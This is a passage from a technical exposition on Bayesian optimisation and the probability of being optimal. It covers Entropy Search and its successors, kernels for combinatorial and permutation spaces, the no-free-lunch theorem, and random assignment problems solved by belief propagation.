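The right quantity to use depends on the consequences of being wrong. Kim, Kim and Song (2022), in *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, study the candidate with the highest probability of being optimal. They point to medical research, where analysts estimate the probability that each treatment is the most cost-effective. Someone who gets a payoff of 1 for naming the optimum and 0 for naming anything else should choose the most probable best, which is B in the example of A and B. Comparing the candidates by mean performance, which they call the risk-neutral approach, favours A.

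One can also use a loss function L(x, x_min), as Hennig and Schuler do, which gives the loss from naming x when the optimum is x_min. The loss is 2 for naming A when B is best, and 10 for naming B when A is best. The expected losses are therefore 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B, and their difference of 2.8 equals the difference in expected cost. Here p_min and the two losses are enough to compare the candidates. With more candidates they may not be, because the loss can vary even when the same candidate is best, and one then needs p(f).

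Some decisions can be made from p_min alone. *LITE* (Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) considers a laboratory that can test only k molecules from a large library and wants to include the best one. If ties have probability zero, the chance of success is the sum of the chosen molecules' probabilities of being best, so the laboratory should test the k molecules with the highest probabilities. Choosing the k with the best expected performance can do worse, because it passes over molecules whose expected performance is mediocre but which might be excellent.

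Someone can also be certain of the lowest cost without knowing which candidate attains it, or the reverse. Suppose she knows that one of two routes takes 5 hours and the other 7, but has forgotten which. She is certain that the lowest cost is 5 hours, and has a credence of 1/2 that each route is the faster one. For the reverse case, suppose worker 1 in the table adds an unknown call-out fee to whichever job he does. The fee raises all six totals by the same amount, so BAC is certainly still the optimum, but its total cost is unknown.

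### Why evaluations alone cannot locate a minimum

Hennig and Schuler argue that, on a continuous domain, evaluations can't be used to judge where a function's minimum lies without a distribution over cost functions. Suppose someone has evaluated a function at finitely many points and claims that its minimum lies at x*. Infinitely many functions pass through all her data and have their minimum at x*, but infinitely many others pass through the same data and have their minimum somewhere else. Judging her claim requires comparing the sizes of the two sets, and giving sizes to infinite sets of functions amounts to choosing a probability distribution over them.

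Some search methods, such as those modelled on biological evolution, don't explicitly define such a distribution. This can make them easier to design, but they can't give the probability that the minimum is in a certain place. At best, they may provide bounds, which also require assumptions. For example, if the function's value can't change by more than 1 per kilometre, a high reading rules out very low values nearby, but the reading itself doesn't show that the function changes so slowly.

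Spreading probability evenly doesn't avoid the problem either. If the side of a square plate is unknown but between 0 and 2 metres, an even spread over lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is below 1 metre. An even spread over areas, from 0 to 4 square metres, gives a probability of 1/4 that it is.

The argument is weaker when the set of candidates is finite. For the workers' table, computing six sums is enough to find the best assignment without any prior. But with 10³² assignments, someone who has evaluated a million of them is in much the same position as the person arguing with the critic, unless she can use the problem's structure, as the Hungarian algorithm does.

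### Gaussian processes

The most common distribution over functions in this field is the *Gaussian process*. Its defining property is that the function's values at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution. To specify one, a person chooses a mean for every point and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. In one dimension, a popular choice is the squared exponential kernel:

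$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The number s sets how widely the values vary, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two points must be before their values are nearly unrelated. Under this kernel, the function is smooth with probability 1.

Suppose the mean is zero everywhere, and someone evaluates the function at x₁ and gets y, without any measurement error. The updated distribution is again a Gaussian process, with

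$$\mu(x) = \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)}\,y, \qquad \Sigma(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{k(x,x_1)\,k(x_1,x')}{k(x_1,x_1)}$$

The expected cost at other points moves in the direction of the result, and it moves most at points close to x₁, where the uncertainty also shrinks most. The new covariances don't depend on y, so one knows before the evaluation how much the uncertainty about each cost will shrink.

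A small example with three points in a row, one length scale apart, and s = 1 shows what this does to p_min. Neighbouring costs have a correlation of 0.61, and the costs at the two ends 0.14. The table gives p_min before the left point is evaluated and after each of three possible results. The last column gives the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how spread out the belief is. It would be 1.58 if the three points were equally likely to be the best.

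| Cost at the left point | Left | Middle | Right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet evaluated | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.55 |
| +1 (expensive) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 0 (average) | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| −1 (cheap) | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 1.28 |

A bad result at the left point raises the probability that the right point is best from 0.38 to 0.66, even though nobody has evaluated the right point. The middle point's probability falls slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20, because the same result suggests that the middle point is bad too. An average result at the left point leaves the belief about which point is best slightly more spread out than before.

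The ends start with more probability than the middle because a smooth function is often still falling when it reaches the edge. Hennig and Schuler find the same effect in continuous regions, where p_min can put positive probability on the boundary itself.

### Entropy Search, step by step

If the goal is to learn where the minimum is, one should evaluate the function where the result will tell one most about it, which need not be where the cost is likely to be low. Villemonteix and colleagues had already proposed a method of this kind in 2009. Hennig and Schuler developed their own version, Entropy Search, which repeats these steps:

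1. Choose a Gaussian process as the prior, and update it on all the evaluations so far.
2. Pick a finite set of *representer points* to stand in for the continuous region. A regular grid would need a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method instead draws points at random, with more of them where expected improvement or probability of improvement is high.
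3. Approximate p_min on these points. No exact formula exists for the probability that one of many correlated normal variables is the lowest. The method uses *expectation propagation*, which replaces each condition "this point is cheaper than that one" with a normal factor and adjusts the factors one after another.
4. For each possible next evaluation, predict how p_min would change under the various results it might give, and average the reduction in entropy.
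5. Evaluate the function where this expected reduction is largest, and start again. When the evaluations run out, use the final belief to name a best guess.

If D stands for the evaluations so far, x* for the unknown optimum and H for entropy, the quantity in step 4 is

$$\alpha(x) = H\big[p(x^*\mid D)\big] - E_{y}\Big[H\big[p(x^*\mid D\cup\{(x,y)\})\big]\Big]$$

For densities, they measure information relative to a uniform distribution over the region. They considered rewarding any large change from the current belief instead, but an evaluation could then score well just by making an unlikely area slightly less unlikely.

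Step 3 is slow because the work grows with the fourth power of the number of representer points. With the default of 50 points, the program took about ten seconds to choose each evaluation. That delay is reasonable if an evaluation requires drilling a borehole, but not if a computer can do it in a microsecond.

Step 5 is greedy because it looks only one evaluation ahead. The work needed to plan all the remaining evaluations together generally grows exponentially with their number. Hennig and Schuler argue that a greedy choice can't go badly wrong here, because no evaluation prevents one from learning the truth later. At worst, an evaluation is redundant. This is less reassuring when only five evaluations are available than when 100 are.

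### How well it worked

Hennig and Schuler first tested Entropy Search on 40 functions on a unit square, drawn from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.1. Each method made 100 evaluations, with a small measurement error (a standard deviation of 0.001), and gave its best guess of the lowest point after each one. Standard local methods, which work downhill from wherever they start, were poor at finding the lowest point overall. The error of Entropy Search levelled off at almost a tenth of the error of the next best method, which chose evaluations by expected improvement. This may be because expected improvement uses a single number as its benchmark, which measurement error can make too low.

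In this test, the methods based on Gaussian processes had exactly the right prior. The second test used 30 functions that varied on many length scales at once, but the methods kept the same prior. They all did worse, and Entropy Search was barely ahead. Neither test's results had error bars.

The ranking also changed with the measure of success. *Regret* adds up how far each evaluated value lies above the true minimum, which matters to a factory that has to accept the output of every trial week. Choosing by probability of improvement gave the lowest regret in the first test, although it was the worst of the global methods at locating the minimum. It kept returning to areas where it had already found low values.

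### Predictive entropy search

Hernández-Lobato, Hoffman and Ghahramani (2014), in *Predictive Entropy Search for Efficient Global Optimization of Black-box Functions*, found an easier way to calculate the same quantity. The expected information that a result y gives about the location x* equals the expected information that x* would give about y. One can therefore write

$$\alpha(x) = H\big[p(y\mid D,x)\big] - E_{x^*}\Big[H\big[p(y\mid D,x,x^*)\big]\Big]$$

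A Gaussian process gives the first term exactly. For the second, the method draws approximate functions from the current belief, finds the optimum x* of each, and calculates how much less uncertain y would be if x* were the true optimum. An exact calculation would have to account for every other point being worse than x*. The method imposes only a few simpler conditions, such as x* being better than the point under consideration and the evaluations so far.

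In a test on 1,000 functions drawn from the prior, Predictive Entropy Search had a significantly lower median error than Entropy Search, which beat expected improvement. Part of its advantage in later tests came from averaging over plausible values of the unknown length scales, whereas Entropy Search uses a single estimate.

Expected improvement was still significantly better on a standard six-dimensional test function and for tuning eight parameters of a walking robot's controller with little measurement error. With ten times the error, predictive entropy search was better. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues suggest that information-based methods explore more, which takes longer in many dimensions and is unnecessary when the function is simple.

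Shahriari, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *An Entropy Search Portfolio for Bayesian Optimization*, also found that no single rule was best on every problem. Thompson sampling, which draws one function from the current belief and evaluates the objective at that function's optimum, did best on one two-dimensional test function. Expected improvement did better on a three-dimensional one but was the worst rule on a set of mining data. They therefore let several rules each propose a point, then evaluated the objective at the proposal expected to leave the least entropy in p_min.

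### Information-based methods in 2025 and 2026

Later methods differ mainly in what they are designed to learn. *Max-value entropy search* is designed to learn the best attainable value, which is a single number however many dimensions the problem has. It is much faster than predictive entropy search. *Joint entropy search* is designed to learn both the value and the location. *Local Entropy Search over Descent Sequences for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to local optima, which are points that no small change improves.

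*A Unified Framework for Entropy Search and Expected Improvement in Bayesian Optimization* (Cheng, Papenmeier and colleagues, 2025) showed that expected improvement is closer to these methods than it looks. After the next evaluation, the best value found will usually still fall short of the best possible one. If measurements have no error and one approximates the distribution of this shortfall with an exponential curve, max-value entropy search picks the same next point as expected improvement. An exponential curve is highest at zero, but the true distribution can peak above zero, so Cheng and colleagues tried a more flexible curve. They report that the resulting rule beat both of the older ones in many cases.

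Others have worked on calculating p_min faster. Sampling becomes slow when there are many candidates, because most probabilities are then tiny and it takes a great many draws to tell them apart. Menet and colleagues treat the candidates' values as independent. In terms of costs, the simpler of their two estimates is

$$p_{\min}(x) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

with κ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is a probability of improvement whose benchmark is an estimate of the lowest cost. For 10,000 candidates, the calculation took 30 seconds, compared with 21 days for a fuller calculation that also assumed independence.

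The simpler estimate gives up some accuracy for speed. In tests on one-dimensional Gaussian processes, it put 13.7% of the probability in the wrong place on average, compared with 37% and 45.6% for two earlier fast methods. Its entropy estimates were still off by about 36%. Independence is also a doubtful assumption for tours, since two tours that share most of their legs have similar lengths.

In *α-PFN*, Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the calculation by training neural networks to predict its result. They generate 100 million artificial data sets from a Gaussian process prior and find the approximate optimum of each underlying function. One network learns to predict the result of an evaluation, sometimes with the optimum's location or value as a hint. The information gain is the amount by which the hint reduces this network's uncertainty, and another network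 learns to predict the gain from the data alone.

In tests by Rakotoarison and colleagues, their method was between 1.6 and 72 times as fast as the standard implementations. On one task, the median running time of predictive entropy search fell from about 100 minutes to 1.4. The solutions were often about as good, as one would expect when both methods calculate the same thing with the same prior. The researchers don't claim the best known results for their method, and they note that plain expected improvement did well, especially on a collection of real tuning problems. Their networks were less reliable on functions unlike those in the training data, and anyone who wants to use a different prior has to retrain them.

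## Priors over cost functions on combinatorial spaces

Gaussian processes rely on a distance between candidates, but assignments, tours and schedules have no obvious one. Someone has to decide which candidates resemble each other before she can learn about untried candidates from those already tried.

### The uniform prior and the no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the woman with the workers' table makes no such decision and treats every cost function as equally likely. If each of the six assignments can cost any whole number from 1 to 30, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, cost functions. Once she learns that ABC costs 11 and BAC costs 8, 810,000 of them remain. ACB costs 14 in 27,000 of these, and the count is the same for every other cost from 1 to 30. She has therefore learned nothing about the other four costs from the two evaluations.

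Her credence in BAC still changes. Each untried total has a 22/30 chance of exceeding 8, so BAC is the sole optimum with probability (22/30)⁴, or about 0.29. But the four untried assignments get equal credences whatever she has found so far, so she has no reason to try one before another. The same was true when she treated the remaining totals as independent draws from a bell curve. That prior reflected what totals in such a table tend to look like, but each total gave no information about the others.

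Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, turned this observation into a theorem about search algorithms. Let d stand for the list of costs, in order, that an algorithm gets from m evaluations. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over all cost functions f. Averaged over all of them, every algorithm performs equally well, including one that always moves to the most expensive neighbour when the aim is a low cost. The reason is that the next untried candidate is equally likely to have any cost, so it makes no difference which one the algorithm picks. English, in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, describes this as a conservation of information and extends the result to a much larger family of distributions.

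The theorem assumes that the candidates and the possible costs are both finite in number. It also assumes that the algorithm learns only the costs of complete candidates, which excludes methods such as branch and bound that use the costs of partial solutions. It counts only evaluations of new candidates, ignoring repeat visits and computing time. The average gives every cost function the same weight, although the result also holds for any prior that draws all the costs independently from one distribution.

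Under these assumptions, one can calculate how well any algorithm should do. If costs run from 1 to 100, the chance that 20 evaluations find no cost of 10 or less is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Wolpert and Macready suggest using such figures as a benchmark. If an algorithm's best cost falls no faster than the benchmark, there is little reason to think the algorithm suits the problem.

The uniform prior doesn't fit real problems. Suppose we swap the totals of ABC and BAC in the workers' example and leave the rest unchanged. ABC, BCA and CAB now add up to 41, and the other three assignments to 47. No table of three workers and three jobs can produce these totals, because the two groups always have equal sums. The uniform prior still gives this impossible cost function the same weight as the true one.

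Wolpert and Macready accept that no class of problems met in practice has a flat prior, but they warn that structure helps only someone who knows it and builds it into the algorithm. They think decades of research on the travelling salesman problem have fitted its algorithms to an implicit distribution over the instances researchers care about, though they find this distribution hard to write down. They also defend using a distribution when there is only one, fully specified cost function. Its lowest point is still "effectively unknown", and they consider a probability distribution in many ways the best way to reflect that.

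### Pairwise models of yes-or-no choices

Many problems consist of a list of yes-or-no choices, such as which of d sites should get a bike-sharing station. Baptista and Poloczek (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization of Combinatorial Structures*, model the value of such a list with one number for each choice and one for each pair of choices:

$$f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j + \sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ij} x_i x_j$$

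Here xⱼ is 1 if site j gets a station and 0 if it doesn't. The pair terms account for how a station's usefulness depends on which other stations exist. With 24 sites there are about 16.8 million candidates but only 301 coefficients, so evaluating one candidate gives information about every other candidate that shares a site with it.

Even 301 coefficients are a lot to estimate if each evaluation takes a week. The method, called BOCS, therefore uses a *horseshoe prior*, which says that most coefficients are close to zero and a few may be large:

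$$\alpha_k \sim N(0,\ \beta_k^2\tau^2\sigma^2), \qquad \beta_k,\ \tau \sim C^+(0,1)$$

σ² is the variance of the measurement error. C⁺ is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, which has a long tail. A small τ pulls all the coefficients towards zero together, and a large βₖ lets a single one escape.

In each round, BOCS draws one set of coefficients from the posterior, looks for the best candidate under that draw, evaluates it and updates the posterior. This is a form of Thompson sampling. If the search for the best candidate were exact, BOCS would pick each candidate with probability equal to its current p_min.

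Baptista and Poloczek tested BOCS on four problems with between 10 and 25 choices. On one set of random problems with ten choices, it was on average about 0.007 short of the true optimum after 100 rounds, compared with about 0.25 for expected improvement with a Gaussian process, but these problems had exactly the pairwise form that the model assumes. A harder test was to simplify a model of interacting magnetic spins by cutting some of its 24 links. In one version, BOCS reached an average score of 0.10 (lower is better), against 0.20 for expected improvement and 0.23 for *simulated annealing*, a random walk that accepts worse candidates less and less often. But simulated annealing did best on a problem from aircraft design, even though it has no model of the cost function.

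Using the single best-fitting set of coefficients instead of a draw from the posterior worsened the score on the spin model from 0.19 to 1.21 with the same search procedure, because the program kept returning to solutions that already looked good. This is fairly direct evidence that the uncertainty in the prior was useful in addition to the pairwise formula.

### Kernels on graphs

A pairwise model misses effects that depend on three or more choices together. Triples can be added, but with 43 choices the model then has 13,288 coefficients. *Combinatorial Bayesian Optimization using the Graph Cartesian Product* (Oh, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, COMBO, that doesn't limit how many choices can interact. COMBO treats every candidate as a point in a network and links two candidates if they differ in a single choice. It then uses a Gaussian process whose kernel spreads information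 through the network much as heat spreads through metal.

If no option is naturally closer to one than to another, this *heat kernel* has a simple formula. Each choice on which two candidates differ multiplies their correlation by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\beta g}}{1+(g-1)e^{-\beta g}}$$

where g is the number of options for that choice and β sets how far information spreads. For yes-or-no choices the factor is tanh β. If it equals 0.9, two candidates that differ in one choice have a correlation of 0.9, and two that differ in ten have a correlation of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. COMBO gives each choice its own β, with a horseshoe prior on these values so that the program can work out which choices matter.

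Oh and colleagues found that COMBO did slightly better than BOCS on a 21-choice problem about food contamination (21.28 against 21.37, lower being better) and about as well on the spin model. The gap was much wider on a satisfiability problem with 60 variables, where the aim is to maximise the total weight of the logical clauses satisfied. COMBO scored 195.65, simulated annealing 187.55 and BOCS 153.67.

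It is often a mistake to credit results like these to the kernel, as Doumont, Picheny and colleagues (2025) showed in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked*. They proved that COMBO and CASMOPOLITAN, a rival method from 2021, use the same kernel for choices with unordered options. Researchers had compared the two methods for years, but the methods also differed in their priors on the scale parameters and in how they searched for the next candidate, and some comparisons had programming errors. When Doumont and colleagues controlled for these factors, the two kernels performed equally well.

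The equivalence also makes the kernel easier to use. With a single β for all choices, it is the squared exponential kernel, applied after giving each option its own 0-or-1 entry. Doumont and colleagues report that a fast, simple program built on heat kernels matches or beats slower, more complicated ones. They also confirmed that some rival methods, unlike heat kernels, do much worse when the optimum lacks a certain structure, so part of those methods' earlier success came from the choice of test problems. In their view, Gaussian processes with kernels of this kind have consistently done best when there is little prior information.

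### Kernels on orderings

A schedule or a tour is not a list of free choices, because each item appears exactly once. With ten items, COMBO's network would contain 10¹⁰ lists, of which only about 3.6 million are orderings. Deshwal, Belakaria and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimization over Permutation Spaces*, compare two orderings by counting the pairs of items that they place in opposite order. This count, the *Kendall tau distance*, is 2 for the orderings 1234 and 2143, which disagree about 1 and 2 and about 3 and 4, but agree on the other four pairs. Writing n_d for the distance between two orderings of d items, they tried two kernels:

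$$k_{\text{Kendall}} = 1-\frac{2n_d}{\binom{d}{2}}, \qquad k_{\text{Mallows}} = e^{-\ell n_d}$$

The Kendall kernel models the cost as a sum of terms, one for each pair of items, where each term depends only on which item in the pair comes first. In the example, its value is 1/3. The Mallows kernel can approximate any cost function on orderings, and its parameter ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades as two orderings become less alike.

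The Mallows version found better solutions than COMBO and the Kendall version on all six test problems, which had 10 to 16 items and included chip layouts and a ten-stop drilling route. Deshwal and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gave to the true costs of orderings it had not been fitted to. The Mallows version did best on all five problems they checked, which makes it more likely that its prior was responsible for the better solutions.

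Neither kernel suits tours well. If distances are the same in both directions, reversing the order of ten cities does not change the length of the round trip. But it reverses all 45 pairs of cities, so both kernels assign the lowest possible similarity to two orderings that describe the same tour.

Comparing all pairs takes much more computation as the number of items grows. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, although about 525 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify any ordering. Xie and Chen (2025), in *From Sorting Algorithms to Scalable Kernels*, use only the comparisons made by merge sort, a standard sorting method, adapted to make the same sequence of comparisons for every input. The number of comparisons then grows roughly as n log n instead of n². They report that their kernel does about as well as the Mallows kernel on small problems and significantly better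 on large ones. However, it loses a symmetry, because rearranging the positions of two orderings in the same way can change the similarity the kernel assigns them.

Their comparison included problems with 15 items, such as a 15-city tour. They could not fully reproduce the figures published for the Mallows method, which they attribute to details missing from the original description, but they ran both kernels under the same conditions. *Space-filling foldover designs for order-of-addition experiments under Kendall tau distance criteria* (2026) also uses the Mallows kernel, to choose experiments on the order in which to add ingredients. If correlations fade quickly with distance, the most informative designs avoid pairs of orderings that are close together.

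### Thirty-six tours out of 181,440

None of these kernels uses the fact that a tour's length is a sum of distances. Suppose a black box returns the length of any tour of ten cities, and the distance between any two cities is the same in both directions. There are 9!/2 = 181,440 tours, but far fewer evaluations are enough to learn all their lengths.

Describe each tour by 45 numbers, one for each pair of cities, with a 1 if the tour goes directly between the two and a 0 if it doesn't. The tour's length is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding distance. Every tour uses exactly two legs at each city, which imposes ten equations and leaves 45 − 10 = 35 dimensions. For n cities the same count gives

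$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}-n=\frac{n(n-3)}{2}$$

Just as two points fix a line and three fix a plane, 36 suitably chosen tours fix a flat space of 35 dimensions. Any other tour T is a weighted combination of them, with weights that add up to 1 (some may be negative), and its length c(T) is the same combination of their lengths:

$$c(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{36} w_k\,c(T_k), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{36} w_k = 1$$

An example with five cities makes it easier to see why this works. There are ten roads, and each tour uses five of them. The other five always form another tour, so the lengths of the two tours add up to the total length of all ten roads. Every such pair has the same total, so for any two pairs, three of the lengths determine the fourth.

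One can build this into a Gaussian process by giving the 45 distances independent normal priors with variance s². The covariance between two tours' lengths is then s² times the number of legs they share. After 36 suitable exact evaluations, the variance of every other tour's length is zero, so only one cost function is left. But identifying the shortest tour still requires calculating the other 181,404 lengths or finding a cleverer method.

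For ten cities this takes a computer less than a second. With 30 cities, the lengths of 406 tours are enough to determine the lengths of all 4.4 × 10³⁰. She can use those 406 lengths to work out a table of distances that gives every tour its correct length, but she must then solve an ordinary travelling salesman problem. Further queries to the black box would give her no new information, so all her remaining uncertainty is logical. If the problem were to assign 30 workers to 30 jobs, the totals for 842 assignments would determine all the others, but the Hungarian algorithm would then find the optimum almost immediately.

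This shows a general limit of surrogate models, which represent ignorance of the costs but not the work needed to find the lowest one. Once the costs are fixed, p_min is by definition 1 for the shortest tour and 0 for the rest, even though nobody yet knows which tour is shortest. Any further evaluation has an expected entropy reduction of zero, so Entropy Search would assign it no value. A Gaussian process with a Mallows kernel would still show some uncertainty after the same 36 evaluations, but only because it leaves out something known about tours. The amount of uncertainty depends on the kernel and on which tours she evaluated, not on how hard it is to find the shortest one.

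The usual benchmarks, such as satisfiability formulas and travelling salesman instances, are fully specified problems whose data the researchers hide from the optimiser. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that specialised solvers exist for satisfiability problems and use these problems only as a testbed. That is reasonable if the aim is to prepare for real black boxes, such as a slow chip simulation, but it provides little evidence about whether these priors would give sensible credences to someone who can read the formula.

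### When every draw is another optimisation problem

Before the 36 evaluations are complete, many cost functions are still possible, and p_min is usually spread over several tours. Estimating p_min from random draws means solving a new travelling salesman problem for each draw, because each draw is a different set of distances. For 30 cities, the standard exact method would take about 17 minutes per draw at a billion steps a second, so a thousand draws would take nearly 12 days.

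No general method of calculating p_min can avoid this difficulty. Someone who is certain of all the distances has a p_min of 1 for the shortest tour, so a program that could calculate p_min for every such prior could also solve every travelling salesman problem. But the difficulty depends on the type of problem. For a 30-by-30 table of workers' costs, the Hungarian algorithm finds the lowest-cost assignment for each draw from the prior so quickly that thousands of draws are practical. With about 10³² possible assignments, the same assignment might never come up twice, but the draws would still show how often worker 1 gets job B.

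Working directly with the candidates' costs doesn't help much either. Hennig and Schuler put the practical limit for their approximation of p_min well below 1,000 candidates. Just storing the covariances between all 181,440 ten-city tours would take about 260 gigabytes.

Practical methods therefore minimise each draw only approximately. In BOCS, a draw gives a *binary quadratic program*, which is hard in the same way as the travelling salesman problem. Baptista and Poloczek relax this problem by replacing each yes-or-no choice with a vector of length 1. Computers can solve the relaxed problem efficiently, and a random direction is then used to round the vectors back to yes or no. Under mild conditions, the loss in quality is at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, and they found the result was often optimal or nearly so. Their other option, simulated annealing,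 needs less computation but has no such guarantee. The Kendall kernel leads to another hard problem, quadratic assignment, which Deshwal and colleagues treat with a similar relaxation.

These shortcuts are good enough for choosing the next evaluation, since a poor choice wastes only that evaluation, but they are riskier for obtaining a credence. If the search misses the true optimum of some draws, the share of draws in which a candidate comes out on top is no longer an estimate of its p_min. That share will tend to be too high for candidates the search reaches easily and too low for those that are hard to find.

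With COMBO and the Mallows kernel, even the approximate route is difficult. *Scalable Combinatorial Bayesian Optimization with Tractable Statistical models*, a 2020 follow-up to BOCS, notes that COMBO has to search a general non-linear function, whereas BOCS searches a well-studied quadratic one. Drawing a whole function under the Mallows kernel is impractical because describing it exactly takes exponentially many terms. COMBO and the Mallows kernel method both use expected improvement instead. COMBO calculates it for 20,000 random candidates, then starts a local search from each of the best 20. This gives a candidate to evaluate next, but not the probability that any candidate is the optimum.

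Another option is to calculate p_min only for a shortlist. The fast formula from *LITE* can handle a list of 10,000, but it needs a mean and a standard deviation for every candidate. The resulting probabilities assume that the optimum is on the shortlist. For 10,000 tours out of 4.4 × 10³⁰, that assumption leaves out nearly all the uncertainty unless there is a separate reason to think the shortlist is good.

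## Priors taken from random instances

The woman with the workers' table already knows every cost, so she has no use for a surrogate model. She can instead get a prior by treating her table as a typical draw from an *ensemble*, a probability distribution over instances, and asking how often some easily seen feature marks the optimum in such tables. The credence of one in 69 that a number near 10³⁰ is prime is the same kind of prior.

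Assignment problems suit this method well, because probabilists have worked out in detail what the optimum looks like when the costs are random.

### Half the rows get their cheapest entry

Suppose a table has n rows and n columns, and each entry is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean m. A draw exceeds c with probability e^(−c/m), so small values are the most common. The assignment problem is to choose one entry from each row and each column so that their sum is as small as possible. David Aldous (2000) proved in *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem* that the probability that the optimum uses a row's k-th smallest entry tends to 1/2ᵏ as n grows. For large n, about half the rows get their smallest entry, a quarter get their second smallest, and an eighth get their third smallest.

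In small tables the cheapest entry has a slightly better chance, exactly 1/2 + 1/(2n) for n rows, which is 2/3 for three rows and 0.52 for 30. This follows from the general formula for expected costs that Linusson and Wästlund (2004) proved in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem*. In the workers' table, workers 2 and 3 get their cheapest jobs, while worker 1 gets his second cheapest. The rows can't all have their cheapest entries if some of these fall in the same column. In a random table with 30 rows, the cheapest entries occupy only about 19 different columns on average.

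This prior is much more informative than equal credences. With 30 rows, equal credences have an entropy of 108 bits. For someone who has sorted each row and knows these frequencies, the entropy is at most about 2 bits per row, or 60 bits in total. This is equivalent to being unsure among about 10¹⁸ equally likely assignments instead of 10³².

To use the size of an entry as well as its rank, she can multiply every cost by n/m. In a large table, the sorted entries of a row then look like a *Poisson process* of rate 1, which scatters points independently along a line with an average of one point per unit of cost. An entry with scaled cost x is in the optimum with probability

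$$h(x) = \frac{e^{-x}\,(e^{-x}-1+x)}{(1-e^{-x})^2}$$

| Scaled cost x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in the optimum | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

In a table with 30 rows and a mean cost of 60, the scaled cost is half the actual cost. An entry of 0 therefore has a 0.5 chance of being in the optimum, an entry of 2 has a chance of about 0.34, and an entry of 4 about 0.21.

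The ensemble also provides an estimate of the lowest total. In the 1980s the physicists Marc Mézard and Giorgio Parisi used a non-rigorous method to predict that its expected value tends to mπ²/6, or about 1.645m. Aldous's paper proves this. Parisi later conjectured that the exact expected value is m(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²). *An easy proof of the ζ(2) limit in the random assignment problem* (Wästlund, 2009) gives a short proof of this formula and shows that the variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. For 30 rows and a mean cost of 60, the formula gives about 97, so she can make a fair guess at the lowest total before she has any idea which assignment achieves it.

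### Deriving the formula

A path can lead from one row through its small entries to their columns, then through the small entries of those columns to other rows, and so on. In a large table, these paths rarely return to their starting point within a few steps, so the rows and columns near any row look like a branching tree.

Now take a row or column v together with everything that branches off below it. Let X be the extra cost of finding v a partner within this branch, compared with leaving v out. If v takes its j-th entry, at cost ξⱼ, then the partner at the other end no longer needs a partner further down, which saves Xⱼ. The best choice for v is the one with the lowest net cost:

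$$X = \min_j\,(\xi_j - X_j)$$

X can be negative, because adding v may let some other row or column avoid a large entry. On an infinite tree, the definition subtracts one infinite total from another, so Aldous uses it only as a heuristic. His proof starts from random variables that satisfy the equation and shows that the matching built from them is optimal.

The X's in separate branches are independent and share a distribution function F. X exceeds y if none of the differences ξⱼ − Xⱼ is y or less, and for a Poisson process the probability of this is

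$$1-F(y) = \exp\!\left(-\int_{-y}^{\infty}\big(1-F(u)\big)\,du\right)$$

Differentiating both sides gives

$$F'(y) = \big(1-F(y)\big)\big(1-F(-y)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the same for y and −y, so the distribution is symmetric about zero and 1 − F(−y) equals F(y). The equation becomes F′ = F(1 − F), and its symmetric solution is the *logistic distribution*, F(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

Consider an entry of cost x that joins a particular row and column. If the optimum leaves it out, both must find partners in their own branches, at an extra cost of X₁ + X₂. The optimum therefore includes the entry exactly when x < X₁ + X₂, so

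$$h(x) = P(X_1+X_2 > x)$$

A free entry is used when the sum of two independent variables, each symmetric about zero, is positive, which has probability 1/2. When the sum is negative, matching the row and column elsewhere saves more than using the free entry. The result for the ranks can also be calculated from this criterion, but Aldous has no explanation for the simple answers π²/6 and 1/2ᵏ apart from the calculation.

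The same approach also applies to travelling salesman problems in which the distances are independent random numbers. Each city needs two legs instead of one partner, so the second-smallest difference replaces the smallest. The average leg of the shortest tour is then about 2.04 in scaled units. This agrees with simulations, although Aldous derived the equation only heuristically.

### Running the recursion on one table

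The same recursion can be run on the costs in a particular table, with no randomness at all. The method is called *belief propagation*, and Salez and Shah (2009), in *Belief propagation*, analyse how fast it works on assignment problems. It keeps two numbers, known as *messages*, for each pairing of a row with a column, one in each direction. All messages start at zero. In each round, the message from v to w becomes

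$$m_{k+1}(v\to w) = \min_{u\ne w}\big[c(u,v) - m_k(u\to v)\big]$$

where c(u, v) is the cost of the entry joining u and v. After any round, the method gives each row the column for which the cost minus the message from that column is lowest.

In the workers' table, the messages start at zero, so workers 1 and 2 both get job A. After one round, the message from job A to worker 1 is 2, the lowest cost of another worker doing that job. The messages to him from jobs B and C are 5 and 4. Subtracting the messages from worker 1's costs gives 1 − 2 = −1 for A, 2 − 5 = −3 for B and 9 − 4 = 5 for C, so he gets job B. The same calculation gives A to worker 2 and C to worker 3. This assignment, BAC, is the optimum, and the next two rounds give the same answer.

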